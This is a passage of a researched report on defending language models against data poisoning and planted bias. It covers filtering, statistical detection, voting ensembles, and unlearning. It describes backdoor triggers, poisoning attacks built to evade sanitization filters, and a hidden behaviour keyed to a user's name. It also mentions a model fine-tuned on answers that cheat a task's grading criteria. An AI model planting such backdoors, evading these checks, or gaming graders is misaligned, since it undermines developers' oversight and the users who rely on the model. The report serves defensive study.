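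Snapshot comparison checks copies of the same page from different dates and flags pages where new comments have appeared. Common Crawl's archive contains many such copies. However, honest readers also add comments between crawls, and a page crawled only once has no earlier copy to compare.

The current pipeline may even favour new comments. Among near-identical documents, Olmo 3's program keeps the most recent one. If a page has changed only because someone added a comment, the program keeps the version with the comment.

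Website owners could also make comments harder to plant, for example by requiring an account or limiting how fast people can post. Graf and colleagues found that 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a widely used publishing system, so changing its default settings could protect many sites at once.

A much stricter rule would admit only pages from approved sites. *Apertus 1.5* reports that, for a large collection of web images, keeping only the sites in a database of crawling permissions would have discarded about 96% of the data, whereas excluding sites that had refused permission removed about 2%. The purpose was to respect website owners' wishes, not to remove slant, but a list of approved news sources could discard a similarly large share if it covered only a small part of the web.

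Respecting site owners' refusals can also affect the balance of the data. If an owner refuses permission now, Apertus excludes older copies of the site's pages too. Many independent publishers refuse, so this could further increase state media's share of the remaining data.

### Whose text do filters remove?

The best-known example of excessive filtering is C4, a collection of web text that Google researchers published in 2020. They removed every page that contained any word from a list of mostly sexual words, whatever the context. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues reported that filtering with such lists also removes non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators, as well as harmless mentions of body parts and identities.

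Filtering can also remove too much text written in minority dialects. For example, a toxicity classifier trained on biased labels would probably filter out too much African American English, leaving the model with fewer examples of how speakers of that dialect write.

More recently, Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that every word list and toxicity classifier they tested removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

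Stranisci and colleagues extended this work in 2026, using sentences from 102,727 web documents. C4's word list flagged 77% of sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about people who are not transgender. It flagged 61% of sentences about women and 47% of those about men.

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they are less conclusive than they look. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, eight of them because of the word list, and 100 of 1,000 about another, 50 of them because of the word list. The word list's rates would be 80% and 50%, even though the filters flagged ten times as many sentences about the second group. The 2026 figures show that the word list accounts for a larger share of the flagged sentences about women and transgender people. They don't show how much more often the filters remove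 such sentences overall.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. The researchers chose many of these sentences because the filters and guard models disagreed on them, so the share could be lower in a random sample. The students judged single sentences, while a developer often has to decide about a whole page.

### Is some toxic text worth keeping?

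Removing toxic text can also make a model harder to correct later. Li and colleagues found the best results when about 10% of a small model's training data came from the forum 4chan. The table compares this model with one trained only on clean text, scoring the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 100 on one standard test.

| Training data | No later correction | Weak adjustment of internal activity | Preference training (DPO) |
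|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

The weak adjustment slightly reduced both models' ability to predict ordinary text, by about the same amount. A stronger adjustment reduced the scores to 19.8 and 2.6, but it damaged the model trained on 4chan text more than the other model. Fine-tuning on example answers gave the 4chan-trained model only a small advantage (37.6 against 39.3).

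Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the models represent toxicity. A model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity with the same internal signals as unrelated ideas, so suppressing it disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, the model develops a more distinct representation, which is easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text than from that of a model trained without it.

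They also cite earlier research in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at answering questions in most subject areas.

Some evidence also supports removing toxic text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, bias fell when researchers removed toxic sentences. A later correction may also not last, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, so a developer who publishes a model's parameters has more reason to remove toxic text at the start.

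The experiment with 4chan text leaves open whether keeping some propaganda would make political slant easier to correct. Developers can recognise most insults without knowing the subject, but they have to agree on what counts as slanted before they can recognise slanted text.

### The politics of a filter

A blocklist reflects the political judgments of the people who write it. Tilde relied on European authorities' judgments about Russian media, and a developer who uses UT1 accepts its maintainers' view of what is fake news. The topic filter also reflects a judgment that all Russian writing on certain subjects is too risky to keep.

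Filters that judge content also have this problem. One question Tonneau and colleagues used was whether Western media censor important information. A "yes" answer supports a pro-Kremlin narrative, but the page's author may be a sincere critic with no connection to Russia. Two coders disagreed on 24% of the pages for this question, compared with 5% for the question of whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. Deleting every page that supports such a narrative would remove opinions as well as propaganda.

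The students who worked for Stranisci and colleagues faced the same choice. They marked 17 sentences for removal because of slanted political framing but wanted to keep 54 because those sentences expressed a political viewpoint. One student thought removing the sentence about asylum and the Democratic Party would lose a political point of view.

### Legal rules on training data

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, limits how much "illegal and unhealthy" information a source of training data may contain. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, a company that offers generative AI to the public must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains such information, the company may not collect data from that source. It must repeat the check after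 collection and filter all training data before use.

The standard also says that people should assess the filtered data by checking at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An automatic check should cover at least 10% of the data and find at least 98% acceptable. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

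The list of harmful content includes discrimination, violence and false information, as well as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. A company that follows the list will therefore remove some criticism of the government, but nothing in the list targets text that favours the government.

The limits are also too coarse to stop a small poisoning attack. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack, and a website with more than 5,000 documents could contain that many and stay below 5%. If one document in 100,000 is poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 4% chance of including any, and the person checking the sample would still have to recognise the poisoned document as harmful. The standard separately requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors.

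The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains no such percentage. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, to examine their training data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against them. Article 15 requires these systems to be protected against attacks, with measures to prevent and detect data poisoning where appropriate. Neither article limits slanted web text in the pretraining data of a general chatbot.

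## Can patterns across a whole dataset reveal planted bias?

Patterns across a dataset can reveal a bias, but they can't show that someone planted it. To change a model, an attacker has to make some pattern more common in the training data, such as a phrase that nearly always appears with one label. A program can search for such patterns even if every record looks normal. However, accidental biases also create strong patterns, as do features that the model should learn, so a person usually has to judge what the program finds.

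### Words that predict a label too well

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, filter data for text classifiers by counting how often each word appears with each label. Suppose a phrase appears in $n$ texts, and a share $\hat p$ of them have a certain label. If the label's share in the whole dataset is $p$, the phrase's z-score is

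$$z=\frac{\hat p-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}.$$

The denominator is the typical difference that chance would produce. If half of all texts are labelled negative, but 95 of the 100 texts containing a certain phrase are, then $z$ = 0.45/0.05 = 9, a score that chance would almost never produce.

But a word with a legitimate link to the label can have the same counts. If "excellent" appears in 100 film reviews and 95 of them are positive, its z-score is also 9, and a classifier should learn this link. Accidental biases can score even higher. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, about 58% of those with the word "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% overall, which gives a z-score of about 41.

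He and colleagues therefore flag only words whose z-scores are at least 18 standard deviations from the average word's. This threshold suits large attacks. If half of all texts have a certain label, a trigger that appears in 10,000 texts, all with that label, has a z-score of 100. A trigger in only 100 such texts has a z-score of 10, barely higher than that of the word "excellent".

After flagging a word, the program deletes every example that contains the word and has the associated label. This removes a planted trigger but repairs accidental bias poorly. Deleting every toxic comment that contains "gay" would leave only harmless comments with that word, and a classifier could then learn to classify abuse containing it as harmless.

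The researchers also built a filter that scores grammatical structures, and one that applies both filters in turn. They tested the filters on film reviews, tweets, news articles and question-answer pairs, with 20% of the training examples poisoned. The attacks inserted rare words, inserted a fixed sentence, or rewrote texts to have a particular sentence structure. The table averages the results over the twelve combinations of dataset and attack. The last three methods in the table look for outliers in a model's internal representation of the data.

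| Method | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| z-scores of words | 97.6% | 6.7% |
| z-scores of words and grammar | 99.2% | 21.6% |
| Comparison with verified clean examples | 92.7% | 21.8% |
| Clustering | 52.6% | 21.1% |
| Principal component analysis | 33.4% | 33.5% |

The word filter caught every example with an inserted word or sentence but was less reliable when the poison was a sentence structure. On news articles, it missed 26% of these examples, and the combined filter missed 7%. That 7% was still enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time.

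The word filter usually worked against smaller attacks too. When attackers used a sentence structure to poison only 1% of the examples, the filter missed 17% of the poisoned film reviews and 0.4% of the poisoned question-and-answer examples.

These tests used small classifiers of a 2018 design. The method also needs labeled data, and the example answers used to fine-tune a chatbot usually have no labels. It finds only the kinds of features the developer has chosen to count. He et al. did not test a trigger based on writing style, for instance.

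### Removing outliers

A more general method is to delete examples that differ greatly from the rest. In input space, a program represents each text as a point whose coordinates are, for example, word counts. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways to find outliers among such points:

- distance from the average of the point's class
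- the same distance, but measured only along the line between the two classes' averages
- distance from the point's nearest neighbours
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the point
- how far the point departs from the main patterns of variation in the data

These defences stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, but none of those attacks had been designed to avoid them. The researchers then developed attacks that took the defences into account. By adding poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

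The defences failed because the attacker can coordinate the poisoned points. Several points placed close together each have near neighbours, so they look normal. Together they can influence the fitted model and the main patterns that the defences use for comparison. Koh and colleagues conclude that outlier detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, such as random errors. Their attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, which is more than most real attackers know. The classifiers were also simple.

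For language models, developers can look for text that another model predicts poorly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this on poisoned data for three tasks, with false alarms limited to 5%. The filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two.

As with the planted advertisements in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned texts were easier to predict than the clean ones. After some training on the poisoned data, the model also predicted the poisoned answers better than nearly all the clean ones. A filter that removed the most predictable answers would have worked very well here, but a developer would have to know in advance that the poisoned answers would be easy to predict. Such a filter would also delete honest answers that are easy to learn.

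Other defences look for outliers in a model's internal representation, where a trigger may set the poisoned examples apart. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data and then records its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each example. One method uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations vary most, and flags examples that lie far out along them. Another is to cluster the examples into groups and treat one group as suspicious.

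In tests by He and colleagues, principal component analysis flagged poisoned and clean examples equally often, so random deletion would have worked as well. Clustering did well on film reviews but missed at least 99% of the poison in five of the six tests on tweets and news articles. It also missed at least 99% in questions and answers when the poison rate was 1% or 5%. Comparison with verified clean examples did much better at a poison rate of 20%, but missed 72% of the poison when the rate was 1%.

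*GradSentry* (2026), which describes a filter based on how each example would change the model, suggests that clustering methods may separate out an "abnormal" group even if all the data is clean.

Newer filters can be much more accurate. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for data that combines images and text. In 19 tests, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. The best older filter caught 46.9% and wrongly flagged 23.0%. But if only 1% of a dataset is poisoned, *TraceGuard*'s filter would delete more than five clean examples for each poisoned one at these rates.

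### Finding the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without further assumptions. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, because a backdoor works only if its trigger strongly affects the model's answers.

To define strength, suppose that exactly $k$ training examples contain a certain feature. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average score for the given label on other examples with the feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more training example:

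$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

For example, if $g$ rises from 0.10 with no examples to 0.90 with 400, the average strength is 0.002 per example. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few pictures of it greatly improve the model's accuracy on that breed, while grass is a weak feature.

The developer doesn't know which feature to measure, so the program searches for a group of examples that strongly support each other:

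1. It trains many models, each on a random half of the data, and records their outputs on every example.
2. For each example $z$, it estimates a weight $w_{z,i}$ for every training example $i$. The weight shows how much the output on $z$ rises if $i$ is in the training data.
3. It looks for a group $G$ of $p$ examples, out of $n$ in total, that maximises

$$\frac1p\sum_{z\in G}\Big(\frac1p\sum_{i\in G}w_{z,i}-\frac1{n-p}\sum_{i\notin G}w_{z,i}\Big).$$

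4. It repeats the search for different group sizes and from 1,000 random starting points each, swapping examples in and out as long as the result improves.
5. It deletes the examples that appear most often in the groups it finds, with more weight for smaller groups.

The formula in step 3 compares the average effect of the group's members on each other with the average effect of all the other examples on them. This approximates the strength of the feature the group shares. If the assumption holds and the weights are accurate enough, the group that maximises the formula is exactly the set of poisoned examples. An exact search would take too long, so the program runs many approximate searches.

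The researchers tested the method against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the models' accuracy on pictures with the trigger was between 11% and 76%. After the program deleted the suspicious examples, accuracy was between 83% and 85% in every test. The best older defence did slightly better in six tests, but the new method beat it by 13 percentage points in one clean-label attack.

The deletions lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The program usually removed a tenth of the data, so when 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 85% of the deleted pictures were clean.

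In one test the assumption initially failed because the dataset contained too much poison. Half of the poisoned examples were enough to teach the model the trigger, so adding another had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the data instead of 50% solved this, but the researchers knew which examples were poisoned and could see that something was wrong.

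The program trained 100,000 models for each experiment, which is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models. It also finds a strongest feature even in clean data, and the model may need that feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that any feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger. This is a good reason to investigate the feature, but not always to delete it.

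### Scoring data by a model's traits

The strongest-feature method requires many trained models, but other methods use one existing model to predict what a model trained on the data will learn. In 2025 Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a language model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes one way to find such a direction. Researchers record the model's activations while it answers in sycophantic roles and in honest ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other.

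Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring a training example with a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$:

$$\text{score}=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $v$ is the trait's direction, $a$ is the model's activations, and $y'$ is the answer the model would give before training. If the training answer measures 3.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer measures 0.5, the score is 2.5. Training on this example would probably make the model more sycophantic. If both answers measure 3.0, the score is zero because the model already answers that way.

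The developer needs access to the model's activations, so the method does not work with a model available only through an online service. The developer must also choose the trait in advance. Scoring 1,000 examples took Kowal and colleagues 142 seconds, mostly because the model had to write its own answers. At that speed, a million examples would take about 39 hours. A simpler version that leaves out the model's own answers took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples.

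*DataShield* (2026) saves time by using the activations at the end of the prompt instead of a complete answer. It scores examples along a direction that represents compliance with requests. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters became much easier to misuse after fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples but stayed safe after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets that were half normal and half bad, with bad examples such as harmful medical advice or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models and measured how "evil" or sycophantic the models were. This shows whether a filter helped, but not what share of the bad examples it caught or what share of the normal ones it wrongly removed.

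The scores worked well when the bad data resembled the trait, as with harmful medical advice and evil. They were less reliable for mistakes in mathematics, where the simpler version sometimes failed completely. Influence functions, which estimate how each example would change the model's parameters, were more reliable for these mistakes but took about eight times as long.

On OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, the simpler version gave the best result. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. About 2% to 3% of this collection is toxic, but nobody had poisoned it for the experiment.

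A filter may have to be recalculated for each model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence functions to find the most damaging examples of bad advice, which differed between models. Removing these examples worked better than removing those that a scoring guide rated most wrong and assertive. The study found no convincing explanation for why the examples it identified were so harmful.

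### Testing a dataset for a suspected bias

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, which used benign-looking text to plant stereotypes, also tests a way to detect them. The method relies on log-linearity, an approximate regularity in how an instruction changes the probabilities of a model's answers. If a model generated a dataset's answers while following a biased instruction, those answers should become slightly more probable when a model's prompt includes the same bias. This can happen even if no answer mentions the stereotyped group.

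For each prompt $p_i$ and answer $r_i$, the program calculates

$$w_i=\log P(r_i\mid p_i,s)-\log P(r_i\mid p_i),$$

where $s$ is a sentence that states the suspected stereotype as a fact. It averages $w_i$ over the dataset and repeats the calculation with 20 control sentences, which have the same grammatical form but neutral content, such as a statement about volcanoes. It flags the dataset if

$$\frac{\bar w_{\text{stereotype}}-\mu_{\text{controls}}}{\sigma_{\text{controls}}}>3.$$

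For instance, if the average for the stereotype is 0.030 and the controls average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the result is 5 and the program flags the dataset.

The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets (63%) and none of 12 neutral ones. Of the six datasets for each type of stereotype, it flagged all six about religion, five about race, three about poor people, and one about gender. The biases that had the strongest effect on models were also the easiest to detect. Twelve neutral datasets are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a test that wrongly flagged one neutral dataset in five would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 12.

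A developer needs the probabilities that a suitable model assigns to each answer. In the study, each model evaluated data it had generated, because models from other families produced false alarms. Developers often do not know which model generated a dataset they have downloaded.

Developers also have to suspect the right bias. The threshold should produce a false alarm less than 0.5% of the time for a single stereotype, but a developer who tested 100 stereotypes could expect up to one false alarm for every two clean datasets. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a written instruction that reflects the trait hidden in a set of preference data, so developers may not have to guess the trait first.

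Mixing in clean data would also weaken the signal, because the score is an average. If only a tenth of the examples in the calculation above came from the biased model and the rest behaved like the controls, the average would fall to 0.012 and the result to 0.5. The biased datasets in the study contained no clean data.

### Language models as judges of training data

Developers can also ask a language model to read each example and decide whether to keep it. This works fairly well for examples of poor quality. *DKL* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to rate question-answer pairs about books in two datasets, and removed every pair rated below 10 out of 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had found badly formed and shrank the datasets by 26% and 32%.

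Well-formed poison is harder to recognise. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics. Each poisoned example looked like normal training data, though the poison was meant to make the trained model reveal other users' questions, not to bias it. A language model that judged each example on relevance, safety, privacy and other criteria detected the poison with 4.1% recall and 1.7% precision. About 2% of the examples were poisoned, so choosing examples at random would have been about as precise.

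The best of three programs for finding unusual text did better, with a recall of 39% and a precision of 37%, but only when it analyzed the answers alone. It found no poison when it analyzed the questions alone. The researchers also set it to flag 2% of the examples, which is close to the true poison rate, a figure that a developer would not normally know.

A judge that sees one example at a time cannot detect that many examples in a dataset push a model in the same direction. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore had language models consider each dataset as a whole and predict whether fine-tuning a certain model on its 1,000 examples would noticeably increase a fault such as sycophancy or deception. Each method's score was the probability that it gave a higher risk to a case where the fault increased than to one where it did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

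Leading models given 100 examples from the dataset scored only between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.80 by dividing up the task. One language model searched the dataset and wrote a report on any harmful patterns, and another rated how consistently the data encouraged each fault. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how common the fault had been in earlier experiments and in the model before training. On a test set where the fault increased in half of the cases, the method was right 70% of the time.

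The researchers then gave these ratings to a language model that filtered individual examples. In a test mixture of normal answers, sycophantic business advice and deliberately poor code, the model found more of the bad examples with the ratings than without them. The researchers also filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, an existing dataset for fine-tuning chatbots. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on multiple-choice tests of their behaviour, but in longer simulated conversations the benefit was within the margin of error.

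Some planted preferences can survive both judges and outlier detection. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 data-level defences, including several of these two kinds, and none reliably removed the preferences.

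## What limits the harm when biased data gets through?

Developers can limit the harm from biased data that filters miss by restricting how much any one record or contributor can change the model's answers. They can sometimes repair a model after training, but this usually requires finding most of the bad data first. They also have to test the finished model for the specific harm they fear, because standard benchmarks can miss it.

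### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a classifier whose answers provably stay the same after a limited number of changes to the training data. It works in three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of $k$ separate parts. For example, a program can turn the record's contents into a number, divide it by $k$ and use the remainder to choose the part.
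2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. For each new input, all the models vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The rule must depend only on the record itself. Otherwise, an attacker who added one record could move other records into different parts and so affect many models.

Suppose 43 models judge a comment, and 31 vote "harmless" and 12 "toxic". Adding or removing a record changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. After nine such changes, the worst possible result is 22 to 21, and "harmless" still wins. A tenth change could reverse the result. In general, if the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is safe against

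$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added or removed records. (The number is one lower if the difference is even and ties go to the runner-up.) Editing a record counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. The 31 to 12 vote is therefore safe against only four edited records.

The guarantee also holds if the data is already poisoned. If an attacker has added up to nine records, the classifier gives this comment the same label as it would have without them. This is true whatever the records contain, so well-formed poison has no advantage over gibberish. But the label can still be wrong, because an accidental bias that runs through the whole dataset will be in every part, and most of the models will vote for the biased label.

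If the rule assigns records by the contributor's account instead of by their contents, all of one account's data goes into one part. The vote is then safe against nine malicious contributors, however many records each adds or edits, but a troll with ten accounts counts as ten contributors. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) also recommends separating data by source, but combining the sources' influence during training instead of taking a vote afterwards.

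### What the guarantee costs

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so dividing the data into more parts makes the individual models weaker. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for three sets of pictures. The last column shows how many records can be added or removed with half of the test pictures still having a correct and guaranteed label.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
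|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

The method works well for handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, it tolerates at most nine changes to 50,000 records, and using more parts weakens the guarantee because the models make more mistakes and the votes become closer.

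The guarantee is much stronger if attackers can change only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the pictures, but uses labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 wrong labels.

The method is harder to use on larger tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested it on small versions of the ImageNet pictures, which have 1,000 classes. A single model was 52.5% accurate, but accuracy fell to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. Training was faster than for the single model because the researchers used smaller models for the parts, but classifying the test pictures took about six to eight times as long with 16 parts.

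With 16 parts, the guarantee covers at most eight changes, but the vote also helped against larger attacks. It reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted with 32 pictures from 70% to 23%. With 128 poisoned pictures, the rate fell only from 95% to 84%.

Dividing the data probably hurts small groups most. In the earlier loan example, the lender had 200 records about group B. Splitting them into 50 parts leaves each model with about four, which is too few to learn much about the group. Voting could therefore protect a small group from planted bias but lead to more mistakes about it that no attacker caused.

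There may be no method of this kind that is much better than voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoned data any method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the individual models learn as much as possible from little data.

The guarantee can still be improved within that factor. Levine and Feizi assume that a single bad record can reverse a model's vote, but many models can withstand more. If each model needed five wrong labels to change its vote, an attacker would need 50 to change ten votes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many wrong labels very wide neural networks can withstand and finds that a few robust models can give a stronger guarantee than many weak ones. The calculation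 does not cover other kinds of poisoning.

### Voting in language models

Voting is harder to apply to text, because changing one word can affect everything that follows. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) has the models vote on one token at a time, and every model then continues from the winning token. The guarantee for a passage is only as strong as the guarantee for its least secure token.

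The largest test used 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a separate part of a dataset of 50,000 example requests to software tools. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the models' vote to a different valid request. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Running all 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

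The guarantees for ordinary conversation are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of preference data into 20 parts and trained three models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their best voting method guaranteed roughly the first eight tokens of an answer against one changed record, but only about one token against nine changed records.

Voting did better against an existing attack than these guarantees suggest. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up chosen subjects. For one model and the subject Tesla, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. An attacker who planned for the vote might succeed more often.

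All the models in these tests started as copies of the same pretrained model, so the vote does not protect against poison in the pretraining data. That would require pretraining many separate models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) reports that such methods can require thousands of models and thousands of times as much data. Voting is therefore feasible for fine-tuning small language models but not yet for pretraining large ones.

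### Changing the training process

Stopping training early is a defence that needs far fewer resources. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, poisoned a film-review classifier so that it judged negative sentences about a certain film as positive. During training, the classifier's ordinary accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while the attack's success rate rose more slowly. Stopping earlier than usual therefore weakened the attack but also lowered accuracy somewhat. However, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success to decide when to stop. The classifier was also far smaller than current language models.

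*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) plants traits in about 5% of a language model's preference data, then tests newer methods, including changing the reward, adjusting the model's internal activity, ignoring certain tokens during training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that explicitly requests the bad behaviour. The model should then associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it.

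A model trained with inoculation prompting can still misbehave when the inoculation instruction is present. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 970 examples. A fifth were answers that cheated on a task's grading criteria, paired with an inoculation instruction, and the rest were the model's own normal answers under an ordinary prompt. With the instruction present, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 15.7% of unrelated questions, compared with about 7% for the original model. Under the ordinary prompt, training hardly changed the rate.

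### Repairing a trained model

The most thorough repair is to delete the bad data and train the model again. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that this can fail because developers often find only some of the poisoned data, and retraining on the rest plants the trigger again. If an attacker supplied 500 poisoned documents and the developer found half of them, the other 250 would still be enough for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

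Poisoned training examples are easier to find when a bad answer is already known. Wallace and colleagues ranked training examples by their similarity to sentences that the poisoned classifier got wrong. A person who checked the top 1,555 of 6,970 examples would find 42 of the 50 poisoned ones. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also starts from a bad answer and uses influence functions to trace it to the training examples responsible.

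A developer can also return to a clean checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the bad data arrived. This is practical if data arrives in batches, such as each month's user ratings, and the developer knows when the attack began. It is less useful for pretraining, because developers usually shuffle the data, so poisoned examples may be present from the start.

Dividing the training data into parts can reduce the computation needed for retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) trains a separate model on each part, so the developer retrains only the models that used the bad data. With 50 parts, the developer retrains one model if all of a troll's data is in one part, but about 32 if 50 bad records are scattered at random. As with Deep Partition Aggregation, dividing the data reduces accuracy more on complex tasks.

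Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of certain examples from a trained model without retraining it. None of the methods in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) completely removed the effect of flipped labels. Later methods do less damage to the model. Schoepf and Foster's method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

How much of the poison's effect remains after unlearning depends on the attack. *MUBox* (2025) found large differences between types of poisoning, even when the developer had identified the poisoned data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods get worse rapidly when the developer has found less than 80% of the bad data.

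Unlearning can also harm the group it is meant to help. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, point out that making a model forget toxic statements about a minority may change how it treats harmless statements about the same people. Their method first increases the model's error on the unwanted examples while keeping its error on unrelated data constant, then restores performance on the closely related examples the developer wants to keep.

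The second stage can undo the first without changing the average error. Suppose the error on each of ten unwanted examples is 2.0 after the first stage. If the second stage reduces eight of the errors to 0.1 and raises the other two to 9.6, the average is still 2.0, but the model has relearned eight examples. Cheng and colleagues therefore sort the errors before and after the second stage, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and penalise the distance between them:

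$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

In this example the distance is 3.8, so the penalty would discourage the change.

Further training on clean data can reduce the harm even if no one has identified the bad examples. Souly and colleagues weakened a backdoor this way, but they did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. Fendley and colleagues call a poison persistent if its effect survives further clean training or other new conditions.

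Clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German words, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time on prompts that mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts.

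Clarke and colleagues argue that the model cannot tell from the poisoned lists alone whether German goes with Michael or with writing numbers. The ordinary lists show that writing numbers is not enough, so the model links German to the name. Clean examples of the same task had the strongest effect, and unrelated instructions alone did not produce it. But the researchers mixed the clean and poisoned data before training, so the experiment does not show that later clean training would strengthen a backdoor.

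### Misinformation in a medical model

A study by Alber, Yang and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* tested whether ordinary benchmarks reveal medical misinformation in a model's training data. The researchers put false medical information into a popular dataset for training language models, according to a summary on PSNet, a US government website on patient safety (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025).

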